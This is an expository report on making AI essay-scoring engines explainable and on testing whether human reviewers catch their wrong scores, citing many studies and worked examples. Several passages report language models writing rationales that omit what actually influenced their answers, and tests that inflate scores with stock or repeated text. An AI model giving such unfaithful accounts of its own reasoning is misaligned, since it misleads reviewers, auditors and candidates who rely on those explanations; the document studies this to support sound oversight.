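Contributions to a score are easier to understand when they come from readable features instead of single words. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained six neural networks on school writing, with about 12,700 answers for each of three tasks. For each task, one network scored Expression and another scored Conventions, which includes grammar and punctuation. Hemenway and Wolfe then described every answer with 61 measurements and trained a second model, a random forest, to imitate the networks by predicting their scores from these measurements.

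The forests reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in the networks' scores on new answers. A simpler summary, with six named groups of features, was the easiest version to read but described the networks poorly. It reproduced only 33% to 57% of the variation, even though the researchers tested it on the same answers they had used to build it.

SHAP values calculated from a forest describe the forest rather than the network it imitates, and the difference matters when someone reviews a single score. If the network's scores have a standard deviation of one mark, a forest that reproduces 81% of their variance will typically differ from the network by about 0.44 marks on a single answer.

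An auditor can learn more, because the general pattern matters more to an audit than any one answer. In all six cases, even for Conventions, the leading feature was "cohesion strength", which combines the number of sentences with the words that neighbouring sentences share. One researcher had listed the features that matched each rubric. Those features accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance of the top 15 features for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions.

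The Conventions networks may have used general quality as a substitute for correct grammar. But the measurements of grammar were also crude, and the researcher's list may have been incomplete. Hemenway and Wolfe could not tell which of these explanations was right. To help distinguish them, an auditor could add grammatical errors to some answers without changing their length and check whether the Conventions scores fall.

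### Engines that score readable qualities first

An organisation does not need an imitation if its engine calculates the score from qualities that people understand. *EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that first scores eight qualities, including thesis clarity, evidence use and grammar, and then calculates the grade from those scores alone. Researchers call this a concept bottleneck. If a teacher thinks the phone answer deserves more for critical thinking because it answers the parents, the teacher can raise that score, and the engine recalculates the grade.

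The design had little effect on accuracy. Its four versions ranged from 1.3 percentage points less accurate to 1.0 points more accurate than the ordinary networks they were compared with. On a measure that gives rare grades as much weight as common ones, two of the four versions did clearly worse, by 1.6 and 3.1 points.

A reviewer can see exactly how the grade was calculated from the eight scores, but not how the model derived those scores from the essay. For example, the model could give a low score for "evidence use" because the essay is short. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the concepts in such models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The labels can also come from another model. Chaudhary and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate theirs and then checked them for consistency. They acknowledge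 that wrong concept scores can produce misleading explanations.

Narrower qualities of a response are easier to check. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) presents AnalyticScore, a method designed for scoring answers of one to five sentences. A language model extracts up to 15 statements from a set of student answers. A model then checks each new answer for each statement, recording 2 for a full paraphrase, 1 for a partial one and 0 for none. A simple formula adds a weight for each of these labels and compares the total with the thresholds for each score.

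For the phone answer, one statement might be "Parents can reach pupils through the school office." If the engine had recorded 0, the reviewer could point to the third sentence, change the label to 2 and recalculate the score. This is much easier to decide than whether critical thinking deserves a 2 or a 3. The labelling step remains opaque, but a person can label the same answer and compare the results. When Kim and colleagues had people do this, their labels agreed well with the engine's (QWK of 0.72 to 0.90, depending on the subject area).

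Across ten questions, AnalyticScore's agreement with human scores was on average within 0.06 QWK of the best opaque system's. That is a small loss of agreement, but the approach suits questions with a limited set of expected points better than long essays. The approach is still unusual. Kim and colleagues report that in a 2023 US competition for scoring maths answers, several entries came close to human accuracy but none met the organisers' criteria for interpretability.

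### Rubric lines with quoted evidence

A prompted language model can give a mark for each line of the rubric and quote the words that support it. For the phone answer, it might return:

| Rubric line | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear position (0–1) | 1 | "Schools should ban phones" |
| Evidence (0–2) | 1 | "people talked more at lunch" |
| Opposing view (0–2) | 1 | "Some parents say they need to reach us", with no reply |
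| Spelling (0–1) | 0 | "definately" |

A reviewer who finds the quotation about parents and reads to the end of the sentence will see the reply, and can correct the mark from 1 to 2. Software can confirm that each quotation appears in the response. But a list of quotations can't show what the model overlooked, so the reviewer still has to read the whole response.

The rubric can be at fault even when the evidence cited for a score is accurate. In a history assessment described in No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)*, essays with more false statements got better scores on average. Pupils who write more, and more ambitiously, have more chances to make mistakes. An engine using a rubric that penalises errors could therefore quote every error correctly and still give an unfairly low mark.

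The line marks may also not be separate judgements. A model could form an overall impression of the phone answer, settle on 3 and divide the marks to match. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied something close to this in 25 small language models. They took 26 good answers from an English test in Taiwan and had another model worsen each one on a single criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. They derived a "direction" for each criterion from the difference in a scoring model's internal activity between the original and worsened answers. They then added these directions to the activity while the model scored the worsened answers.

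Adding the grammar direction to an answer with worsened grammar usually raised its score, but so did adding the vocabulary direction. Across all the tests, the matching direction had an advantage of only 0.007 points, less than 2% of its effect. The result was similar for the seven models that agreed most closely with human markers.

These models had at most about 10 billion parameters and weren't trained to follow instructions. None of their scores reached a correlation of 0.8 with human scores, so larger commercial models may behave differently. The researchers also measured one overall score, which could reasonably rise when either quality improves. Human markers may also let an overall impression influence their separate marks. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that separate marks for grammar and vocabulary carry separate information. It can test this by worsening only the grammar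 in a response and checking which marks fall.

Some test providers separate the criteria by design. Huang and colleagues describe how Duolingo divides writing ability into parts and lets a language model's rating affect the total only through the part it belongs to. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) lists four criteria for writing: content, coherence, grammar and vocabulary. It also explains that the AI uses many language features as clues rather than judging as a human rater does. The guide's comments on sample answers use the four criteria and can help a teacher understand what a score means, but they don't show how it was calculated.

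### A model's written rationale

For the phone answer, a language model might write, "The response takes a clear position and gives a relevant example, but it does not answer the parents' objection." The reviewer can check each part of this explanation, and the last part is false. The explanation doesn't show whether the supposed lack of a reply lowered the score.

A language model's explanation of its answer can omit something that influenced that answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. Kim and colleagues cite this study and similar findings from 2025 as reasons to reject rationales that models write when prompted as explanations of how they reached a score.

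Early work on writing tests mostly did not examine whether a model's stated reasons produced its scores. Also in 2023, Ben Naismith and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the coherence of English learners' writing and give reasons. The ratings were close to those of human experts and the reasons were clear, but neither result shows that the reasons produced the ratings. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) measured how similar the two kinds of rationale were. Similarity doesn't show how the model reached its score either, because a model could write the same rationale as a human marker after scoring the essay on its length.

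### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

*RFEval* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of faithfulness and proposes a practical one, which requires a model's stated reasoning to be consistent with its answer and to influence that answer. The paper tests for influence by inserting contrary reasoning into the model's output and checking whether what follows changes.

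Suppose the model's explanation is that the phone answer lost one mark for ignoring the parents' objection and another for spelling. An exam organisation can run a simpler test of this explanation by changing the response and scoring it again.

| Change to the answer | Result if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|
| Add "so parents can still reach us" after the office phone | Score rises |
| Delete the reply about the office phone | Score stays the same |
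| Correct "definately" | Score rises |
| Change "box" to "basket" | Score stays the same |

The deletion is especially informative. If the score falls, the model had been giving credit for a reply that it claimed was missing.

Because a prompted model may give different scores to the same text, the organisation should score each version several times. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 marks, scoring each version ten times gives a margin of error of about ±0.44 marks for the difference between their average scores, which is small enough to detect a change of one mark.

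An explanation can be correct even if changing a feature it cites doesn't change the score. If the answer contained two misspellings and the model correctly cited both, correcting only one would leave the spelling mark at 0. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes the same weakness in tests that insert one word at a time. These tests miss a reason when another sufficient reason is already present. The organisation should therefore also change all the cited features together.

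*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of scores for maths lessons. The models read transcripts and rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. For eight fine-tuned networks, the researchers used SHAP to choose the ten most influential sentences. They asked nine language models to choose ten sentences themselves. To test whether the chosen sentences mattered, they deleted them one by one and rescored the transcript each time.

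Deleting the sentences that Qwen3 235B, a 2025 model, had chosen to explain its score lowered the score it gave by about 0.39 points in total, the largest shift for any model. Deleting random sentences of similar length barely changed the score, so Qwen's choices were partly faithful to what had influenced it. For Mistral Small the total shift was only 0.03, so an organisation can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

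Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP's choices are more faithful than the language models' choices, but their evidence is mixed. On average, the ten deletions shifted the fine-tuned networks' scores by 0.18 points and the language models' scores by 0.17. The same shift means more for the fine-tuned networks, because they bunched their scores in the middle of the scale. SHAP's choices also had more effect when the researchers applied them to other models, but an explanation can be faithful to one model without identifying what affects another model's score. Explaining the scores also had little value because they were so inaccurate. The best network's average error was 0.96 points, no better than giving every transcript the median score.

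**Changing something irrelevant.** Acuity Insights, a company that tests personal and professional skills, examined its own scoring engine by changing something irrelevant in students' answers. Students read a scenario, such as a quarrel between two project leaders, and write what the people should do. GPT-5 models rate features of the answer, and a regression formula combines the ratings into a score from 1 to 5. For *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) altered 545 answers, which averaged 54 words, slightly longer than the phone answer.

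| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Restate the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Alter 30% of the characters | 2.98 |
| Alter 50% of the characters | 1.70 |

Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer without raising the average score. Walsh and Ivan contrast their result for repeated answers with that of an older neural engine, which raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale when the text appeared twice. Adding the stock sentence did raise scores slightly, which a coaching company could exploit. The engine's insensitivity to spelling suits this test, which doesn't assess spelling.

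These figures are averages, so an organisation should also count how many individual scores changed, as it would when switching engines.

### What No More Marking's AI judges reward

No More Marking, a British assessment company, uses comparative judgement, which normally produces no explanation of a score. A judge sees two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and software combines many such choices into a scale. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the choices and people make the rest, so that a person sees every piece of writing twice.

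Christodoulou and Wheadon had used AI judges for a year when they examined, in *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), whether the judges rewarded the right things. Two people typically agreed on which piece of creative writing was better about 85% of the time, and AI agreed with people 82% to 83% of the time. In schools split between AI and human judges, pupils' results in one session predicted their results in the next about equally well with either kind of judge. The AI's scores for Australian pupils in Years 2 to 6 also followed the expected pattern of rapid early progress that later slows.

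After each assessment, Daisy Christodoulou, the company's director of education, also reads the strongest and weakest essays and reviews the largest disagreements between AI and people. Most of the large disagreements happened because people pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports some smaller disagreements in which the company thought the AI was wrong.

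This is useful evidence that the AI's choices resemble human ones, but it doesn't show which features of the writing they depend on. Christodoulou and Wheadon note that an AI could be consistent while measuring only length. Older pupils also tend to write more, and a pupil who writes a lot in one session may do so in the next. Judging by length alone might not produce 82% agreement, but judging by a mixture of length and quality could. Reading the cases where people and the AI disagree can't settle this either, because it misses any fault they share.

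Christodoulou has tried to think of a way to get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges but has not found one. The company lists adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to fool a system, among its next steps. A direct test would be to add empty sentences to a weak essay and see whether it beats essays it previously lost to.

The company could also ask its AI judges for reasons. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model picks the better of two items and names the features on which it is better. A statistical model then estimates a score for each item on each feature and links these scores to the overall choices. This would break each preference down into feature scores that people can read, but those scores depend on the reasons the judge gives. The company would still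 have to alter the essays to find out whether those reasons affected the judge's choices.

### Which explanations help a reviewer

For the phone answer, the most faithful explanation is among the least useful to the reviewer. The sum of weights accounts for the whole score but includes nothing about the parents. The SHAP value of 0.4 shows that the reply had some effect, but not how much credit it deserves. According to the rubric line, the reply is missing, which the reviewer can disprove in a few seconds.

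Checking an explanation's claims against the response is useful even if the explanation doesn't reflect how the model produced the score. A false claim is a reason to look more closely, but the score may still be right because the model may not have used that claim. Even if every claim is true, the score may be wrong because the model ignored something important. The reviewer therefore needs to mark the response against the rubric and use the explanation to find where their judgement differs from the model's.

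The most useful explanation gives a mark for each rubric line, the evidence for it and a specific reason for every mark withheld. A reason such as "does not answer the parents' objection" is easy to check, unlike "lacks depth", which could accompany almost any score. For short answers with a few expected points, labels like those in AnalyticScore serve the same purpose. This format helps less with a long essay that a marker must judge as a whole, because accurate quotations don't settle which level fits best.

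The organisation should show the explanation, like the engine's score, only after the reviewer has chosen a mark, because a persuasive explanation could make the reviewer trust the engine too much. Feature weights, SHAP values and altered responses are more useful to auditors, who need to know whether the engine gives marks for the right things across many candidates.

Candidates need faithful explanations more than reviewers do. A candidate who reads that they lost a mark for spelling may spend months practising spelling or decide not to appeal. EU law may also entitle them to an explanation of the procedure that was actually used. If the organisation hasn't tested whether the model's rationale is faithful, it can send the candidate the reviewer's own reasons for the final mark, but it shouldn't present the model's rationale as the cause of the score.

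## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong scores

An organisation that sends candidates a reviewer's reasons relies on that reviewer to notice when the engine's score is wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, PNAS Nexus) tested this on 1,339 working teachers in Greece.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with five answers, a list of which were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so it deserved 2. A computer randomly chose the version and whether to attribute the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. In either version, a teacher who kept the 5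 would be three points away.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh marks, the AI label increased the remaining gap by 22% (0.30 ÷ 1.38) after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as subject, age and experience. The unadjusted difference is 0.20, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

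The label had less influence than the overall results might suggest. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers left almost half of the three-point error uncorrected, and they left nearly two-thirds of the error in the lenient mark, even though they could work out the fair mark from the list of right answers with simple arithmetic.

After marking, the teachers rated the source of the suggested mark on five qualities. A statistical analysis linked about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Goulas and colleagues, who treat this analysis as suggestive, conclude that teachers let a strict AI mark stand when they see the system as competent and accountable, but are more sceptical of a lenient one. The ratings only partly support this explanation, because on average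 teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even in the harsh version. Teachers may also have been using the ratings to justify the marks they had just chosen.

The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and it was close to zero among the rest. The intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain.

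A short vignette is a limited guide to real reviewing. Each teacher judged one exercise, with one size of error and nothing at stake for a real pupil. Reviewers of real essays have no list of right answers and get tired, so they might miss more errors. Reviewers who know the engine's record, or who must answer for the result, might check more carefully. The experiment also had no group that marked without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap the suggested 5 caused.

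Two registered trials include such a group, though neither registration reports results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to compare no AI grade, an AI grade, and an AI grade with a short rationale. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten scripts, some of them with an assistant designed to be harsh.

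### Automation bias and anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later judgements. Unlike automation bias, it does not require a machine. Suppose a reviewer would have given an essay 5, but sees a 3 first and settles on 4. If a colleague's 3 would have had the same effect, the cause is anchoring. In the Greek experiment, the extra 0.30 points came from the AI label, while any pull from the colleague's mark was anchoring.

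Researchers measure the pull with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final mark − own first mark) ÷ (suggested mark − own first mark)

In the example, the weight is (4 − 5) ÷ (3 − 5) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A statistical model of the final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Giving the AI that much weight may be sensible, since an independent adviser who is as good as you are deserves equal weight. With no time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they saw the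 AI's estimate.

To measure automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been correct without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In 29 cases, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI reduced the average error but caused more wrong decisions at the threshold than it prevented, and the same could happen at a pass mark.

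The 7% understates how often a wrong suggestion misleads experts, because the 560 estimates include every one for which the AI was right. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so some experts may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to it.

Removing the word "AI" from the reviewer's screen might reduce automation bias, but the score would still anchor the reviewer's judgement. Hiding the score until the reviewer has chosen a mark deals with both problems.

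### Whether people and AI do better together

AI advice usually makes people more accurate, but people with AI often do worse than the AI would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone. Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23.

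*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 results, combining a person with AI gained 0.46 when the person was better at the task and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. The loss isn't inevitable, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

The newer analysis used AI agents to find and code the studies, with small checks by the researchers, and its results vary greatly between experiments. It still gives reason for caution about evaluating review by comparing assisted markers with unassisted ones, because assisted markers can do better than unassisted ones and still produce worse marks than the engine.

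*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an early study, shows both outcomes. Five experienced teachers and ten trainee teachers in China first marked the same 50 English essays alone. They then saw the score, confidence and explanation from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and could revise their marks.

| Marker | Average QWK alone | Average QWK after seeing the AI's output |
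|---|---|---|
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| AI | 0.73 | – |

After revising their marks, the experienced teachers did better than the AI, but there were only five of them and their improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The trainees improved significantly but still did worse than the AI alone, so as reviewers they would on average have made its scores worse. The study had no control group that revised its marks without seeing the AI's output, so part of both groups' improvement may have come from taking a second look at the essays.

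What reviewers see also affects whether they catch errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, October 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which online workers checked whether chatbot-written sentences were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of its output. The main comparison used 280 sentences about which the AI had low confidence.

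When the AI's verdict was right, workers who saw only the search results and quotations, and not the verdict, were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unassisted workers. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted workers (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Workers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted workers when it was wrong, even when a confidence figure was added.

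A majority vote of workers with evidence decided these 280 sentences, and the AI decided the rest. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This is one of the few results in which people and AI together did better than either alone, and it depended on giving people the cases where they were stronger than the AI.

The benefit of assistance didn't last. In a later round, workers from the same pool had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation therefore can't assume that a screen that helps new reviewers will still help them once they have more practice.

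Fact-checking differs from marking because the evidence comes from outside the text. For an essay, the equivalent would be to highlight the passages relevant to each rubric line without giving any marks. Highlights could also lead a reviewer to miss something the engine overlooked, such as the reply to the parents in the phone answer, so this design needs its own test.

### Warnings and absorbed errors

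The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and a warning is the simplest way to try to achieve this. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings with an invented medical task. Participants decided whether each tissue image contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 images and wrong advice on the other ten, which were all of one kind.

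| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors on the ten images, with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | None | 29% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% |
| | General warning that AI can be wrong or biased | 17% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% |
| | The same general warning | 32% |

In the third experiment, people who worked without the AI made errors on 4% of these images. The general warning that had worked in the second experiment made no significant difference here, and the warned group still made eight times as many errors as people without the AI. A warning takes little effort, so it is worth giving, preferably as an error rate, but it is weak protection against such errors.

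People can also carry an AI's errors into their own later work. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used the same kind of task, but switched the AI off halfway through for one group and on for another. The group that started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical images while it was on and 33% after it was off. The group that started alone misclassified 7%, which rose to 37% once the AI came on, even though they had already classified 40 images unaided. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing that a system makes mistakes isn't enough to resist them.

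A warning may limit this carry-over. In the third of the 2026 experiments, error rates after the AI was turned off were 24% for unwarned people, 15% for warned people and 6% for those who had never had the AI. However, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

The participants were students and online volunteers doing an easy visual task, so experienced markers might pick up less of an engine's bias. Even so, some of the people who provide an organisation's reference marks should never have worked with the engine. Someone who has spent weeks reviewing its scores may have learned to mark informal writing too low, as the engine does, and would then repeat that error even when marking blind.

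### Conditions for meaningful review

The best-supported condition is that reviewers mark the response before they see the engine's score. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring a decision before showing AI advice reduced over-reliance. But the score can still influence reviewers once they see it. Rosbach's experts made their own estimates first but still moved almost halfway to the AI's. The software should therefore lock the reviewer's first mark, and a second person should resolve any large disagreement. Any savings then have to come from reviewing fewer responses.

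If the organisation wants to help reviewers before they mark, showing them evidence without a score is safer than showing them a score with reasons. The support for this comes mainly from the fact-checking experiments, so it is weaker than the support for having reviewers mark first.

Reviewers also need enough time to read the whole response. When Rosbach and colleagues gave experts ten seconds per image, automation bias was no more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. But more time doesn't guarantee more care. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated, although workers who took longer did catch more wrong figures once the researchers allowed for other differences. An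 organisation can time its markers when they mark blind and allow reviewers about as much time.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the engine, but the Greek teachers had it and still left much of the error in place. Overruling must also be easy. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the workers had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They missed more of the wrong figures than the other workers did, but also rejected fewer correct ones. The organisation can make agreeing and overruling take equal effort by requiring a mark and a short reason for every response, even when the reviewer agrees with the engine. An "approve" button next to an empty comment box makes agreeing easier than overruling.

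Expertise helps reviewers catch wrong scores, but job titles and qualifications are poor evidence of expertise. The experienced teachers in Xiao and colleagues' study were better reviewers than the trainees, and the more experienced experts in Rosbach's study relied less on the AI. In Greece, however, the teachers with postgraduate degrees were among those who deferred to the harsh AI mark. Beck and colleagues found that workers sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more correct figures. It is better to choose reviewers by how they perform on responses with known marks.

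The evidence on feedback is the most limited. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor starting the task with three wrong figures made a consistent difference. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training must show them how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The Greek team is developing such a programme. None of these experiments tested the obvious form of feedback, showing reviewers the wrong scores they missed.

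### Planting known wrong scores

Beck and colleagues' experiment is a good model for testing an organisation's own reviewers, because the researchers knew which figures were wrong. An organisation can do the same with old responses whose results are final, so that no candidate is affected. The responses need reference marks from blind markers. The organisation replaces some of the engine's correct scores with wrong ones, leaves others correct, and mixes all the responses into the reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, but not which responses are part of them.

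The planted errors should resemble real ones. The best source is the engine's own mistakes from its validation study, with their original confidence figures and explanations. The set should include both scores that are too harsh and scores that are too lenient. Errors should also be about as rare as in real work, because reviewers who find one in every fourth response may become unusually alert.

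Suppose the organisation plants 50 wrong scores among 450 correct ones over several weeks:

| | Wrong score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer corrects or changes it | 30 | 9 |
| Reviewer leaves it wrong or keeps it | 20 | 441 |
| Total | 50 | 450 |

The detection rate is 30 ÷ 50 = 60%. Its margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 planted errors. If a few reviewers account for most of the misses, the uncertainty is greater than this formula gives.

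Fifty errors are also too few to judge individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each sees only five errors, and a reviewer whose true detection rate is 60% would catch two or fewer about a third of the time.

The organisation needs to define what counts as a correction before it starts counting them. A reviewer who raises a 5 to a 6 when the work deserves an 8 has changed the score without correcting it. It is reasonable to count a change as a correction only if the new mark is within the normal tolerance of the reference mark, and to report partial changes separately.

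Detection also depends on the kind of error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. If reviewers of essay scores caught 82% of obvious errors and 31% of conceptual ones, they would catch about 72% of the errors in a test with 40 obvious and ten conceptual errors, but about 57% in a test with equal numbers of each. The organisation should therefore report a detection rate for each kind of error and plant enough errors of each kind to measure it.

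The second column of the table, which is just as important, shows that reviewers changed nine of the 450 correct scores, a false-change rate of 2%. If 10,000 real scores included 400 wrong ones, reviewers would, at the measured rates, correct 240 of these but wrongly change 192 of the 9,600 correct scores. The 10,000 reviews would therefore reduce the number of wrong scores only from 400 to 352.

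In general, review reduces the number of wrong scores only if:

detection rate × share of scores that are wrong > false-change rate × share that are correct

With 4% of scores wrong and a detection rate of 60%, reviewers correct more scores than they spoil only if the false-change rate is below 2.5%. The measured rate is 2%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so this test can't establish whether review reduces the number of wrong scores. If a better engine gave only 200 wrong scores in 10,000, the same reviewers would correct 120 and spoil 196, leaving more wrong scores than before. Review could still be worthwhile if it replaced a few large errors with more small ones.

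The override rate, the share of scores that reviewers change, hides all of this because it adds the two kinds of change together:

override rate = detection rate × share wrong + false-change rate × share correct

In the example with 400 wrong scores, reviewers make 240 + 192 = 432 changes, an override rate of 4.3%. Reviewers who missed every wrong score but changed 4.5% of the correct ones would also make 432 changes.

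The organisation can also use planted errors to compare ways of running the review. It could randomly assign half of its reviewers to mark before seeing the engine's score and let the others see it first. With about 80 planted errors in each group, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share caught from 60% to 80%. To test feedback, it could show a random half of the reviewers the errors they had missed, then plant new errors for both groups a month later.

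## Choosing which responses people review

Reviewers can correct a wrong score only if they see the response. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 essays and a person needs five minutes to mark each one. Reviewing them all would take more than 800 hours, while reviewing a fifth would take about 170. The benefit of the smaller review depends on how many of the engine's wrong scores it includes.

### Calculating how many wrong scores remain

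The result depends on five quantities:

- e, the share of the engine's scores that are wrong
- r, the share of responses that people review
- c, the share of the wrong scores that reach a reviewer
- d, the share of those that the reviewer corrects
- s, the share of right scores that a reviewer spoils

Reviewers see a share c of the engine's errors and correct a share d of what they see. This leaves e(1 − cd) of all scores wrong. Reviewers also see right scores. They review a share r of all responses, of which ec have wrong scores, so the other r − ec have right ones, and reviewers spoil a share s of these. Adding the two parts gives:

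share of wrong final scores = e(1 − cd) + s(r − ec)

Suppose the engine gets 8% of the 10,000 scores wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of the wrong scores they see but change 3% of the right ones to wrong ones. If a computer picks a fifth of the essays for review at random, they will contain a fifth of the errors on average, so c equals r. A better rule might send reviewers half of the errors in the same number of essays.

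| Method | Essays reviewed | Wrong scores among them | Corrected | Right scores spoiled | Wrong scores left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Random fifth | 2,000 | 160 | 96 | 55 | 759 |
| Fifth with half the errors | 2,000 | 400 | 240 | 48 | 608 |
| All essays | 10,000 | 800 | 480 | 276 | 596 |

In 170 hours, random review removes only 41 wrong scores, while the better rule removes 192. Reviewing the other 8,000 essays as well would take five times as long in total and remove only a net 12 more, because reviewers would correct 240 wrong scores but change 228 correct ones to wrong ones.

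A bad rule for choosing essays can also increase the number of wrong scores. With these figures, reviewing 2,000 essays reduces that number only if those essays contain more than about 12% of the engine's errors.

The formula counts every wrong score equally, whether it is off by one point or causes someone to lose a university place. It also uses the same value of d for every case, although the cases a rule selects may be harder to correct than average.

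### What each method catches, misses and costs

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full double marking | Any error where the second marker disagrees with the engine | Errors that the marker and the engine share | A full reading of every response, and a third mark where the two differ |
| Random sample | Every kind of error, in proportion to how common it is | Most individual errors | A few hundred careful markings |
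| Low confidence | Errors on responses that could plausibly get several scores | Errors that the engine makes with high confidence | Depends on the threshold |
| Disagreement between models | Errors that only some models make | Errors that all the models make | Several models' scores for each response, and the reviews |
| Unusual responses | Off-topic, copied or garbled answers and some attempts at cheating | Wrong scores for ordinary answers | Extra detection software, and usually few reviews |
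| Scores near a boundary | Errors that are likely to change a result | Large errors that put a candidate far from the boundary | Depends on how many candidates are close, and results may have to wait |

In full double marking, unlike in the "all essays" row of the previous table, the second person marks blind and so should notice more of the engine's errors. The 10,000 essays would take about 920 hours if one in ten needed a third mark. The organisation also gets an independent human mark for every response, so it doesn't need a separate sample to monitor the engine.

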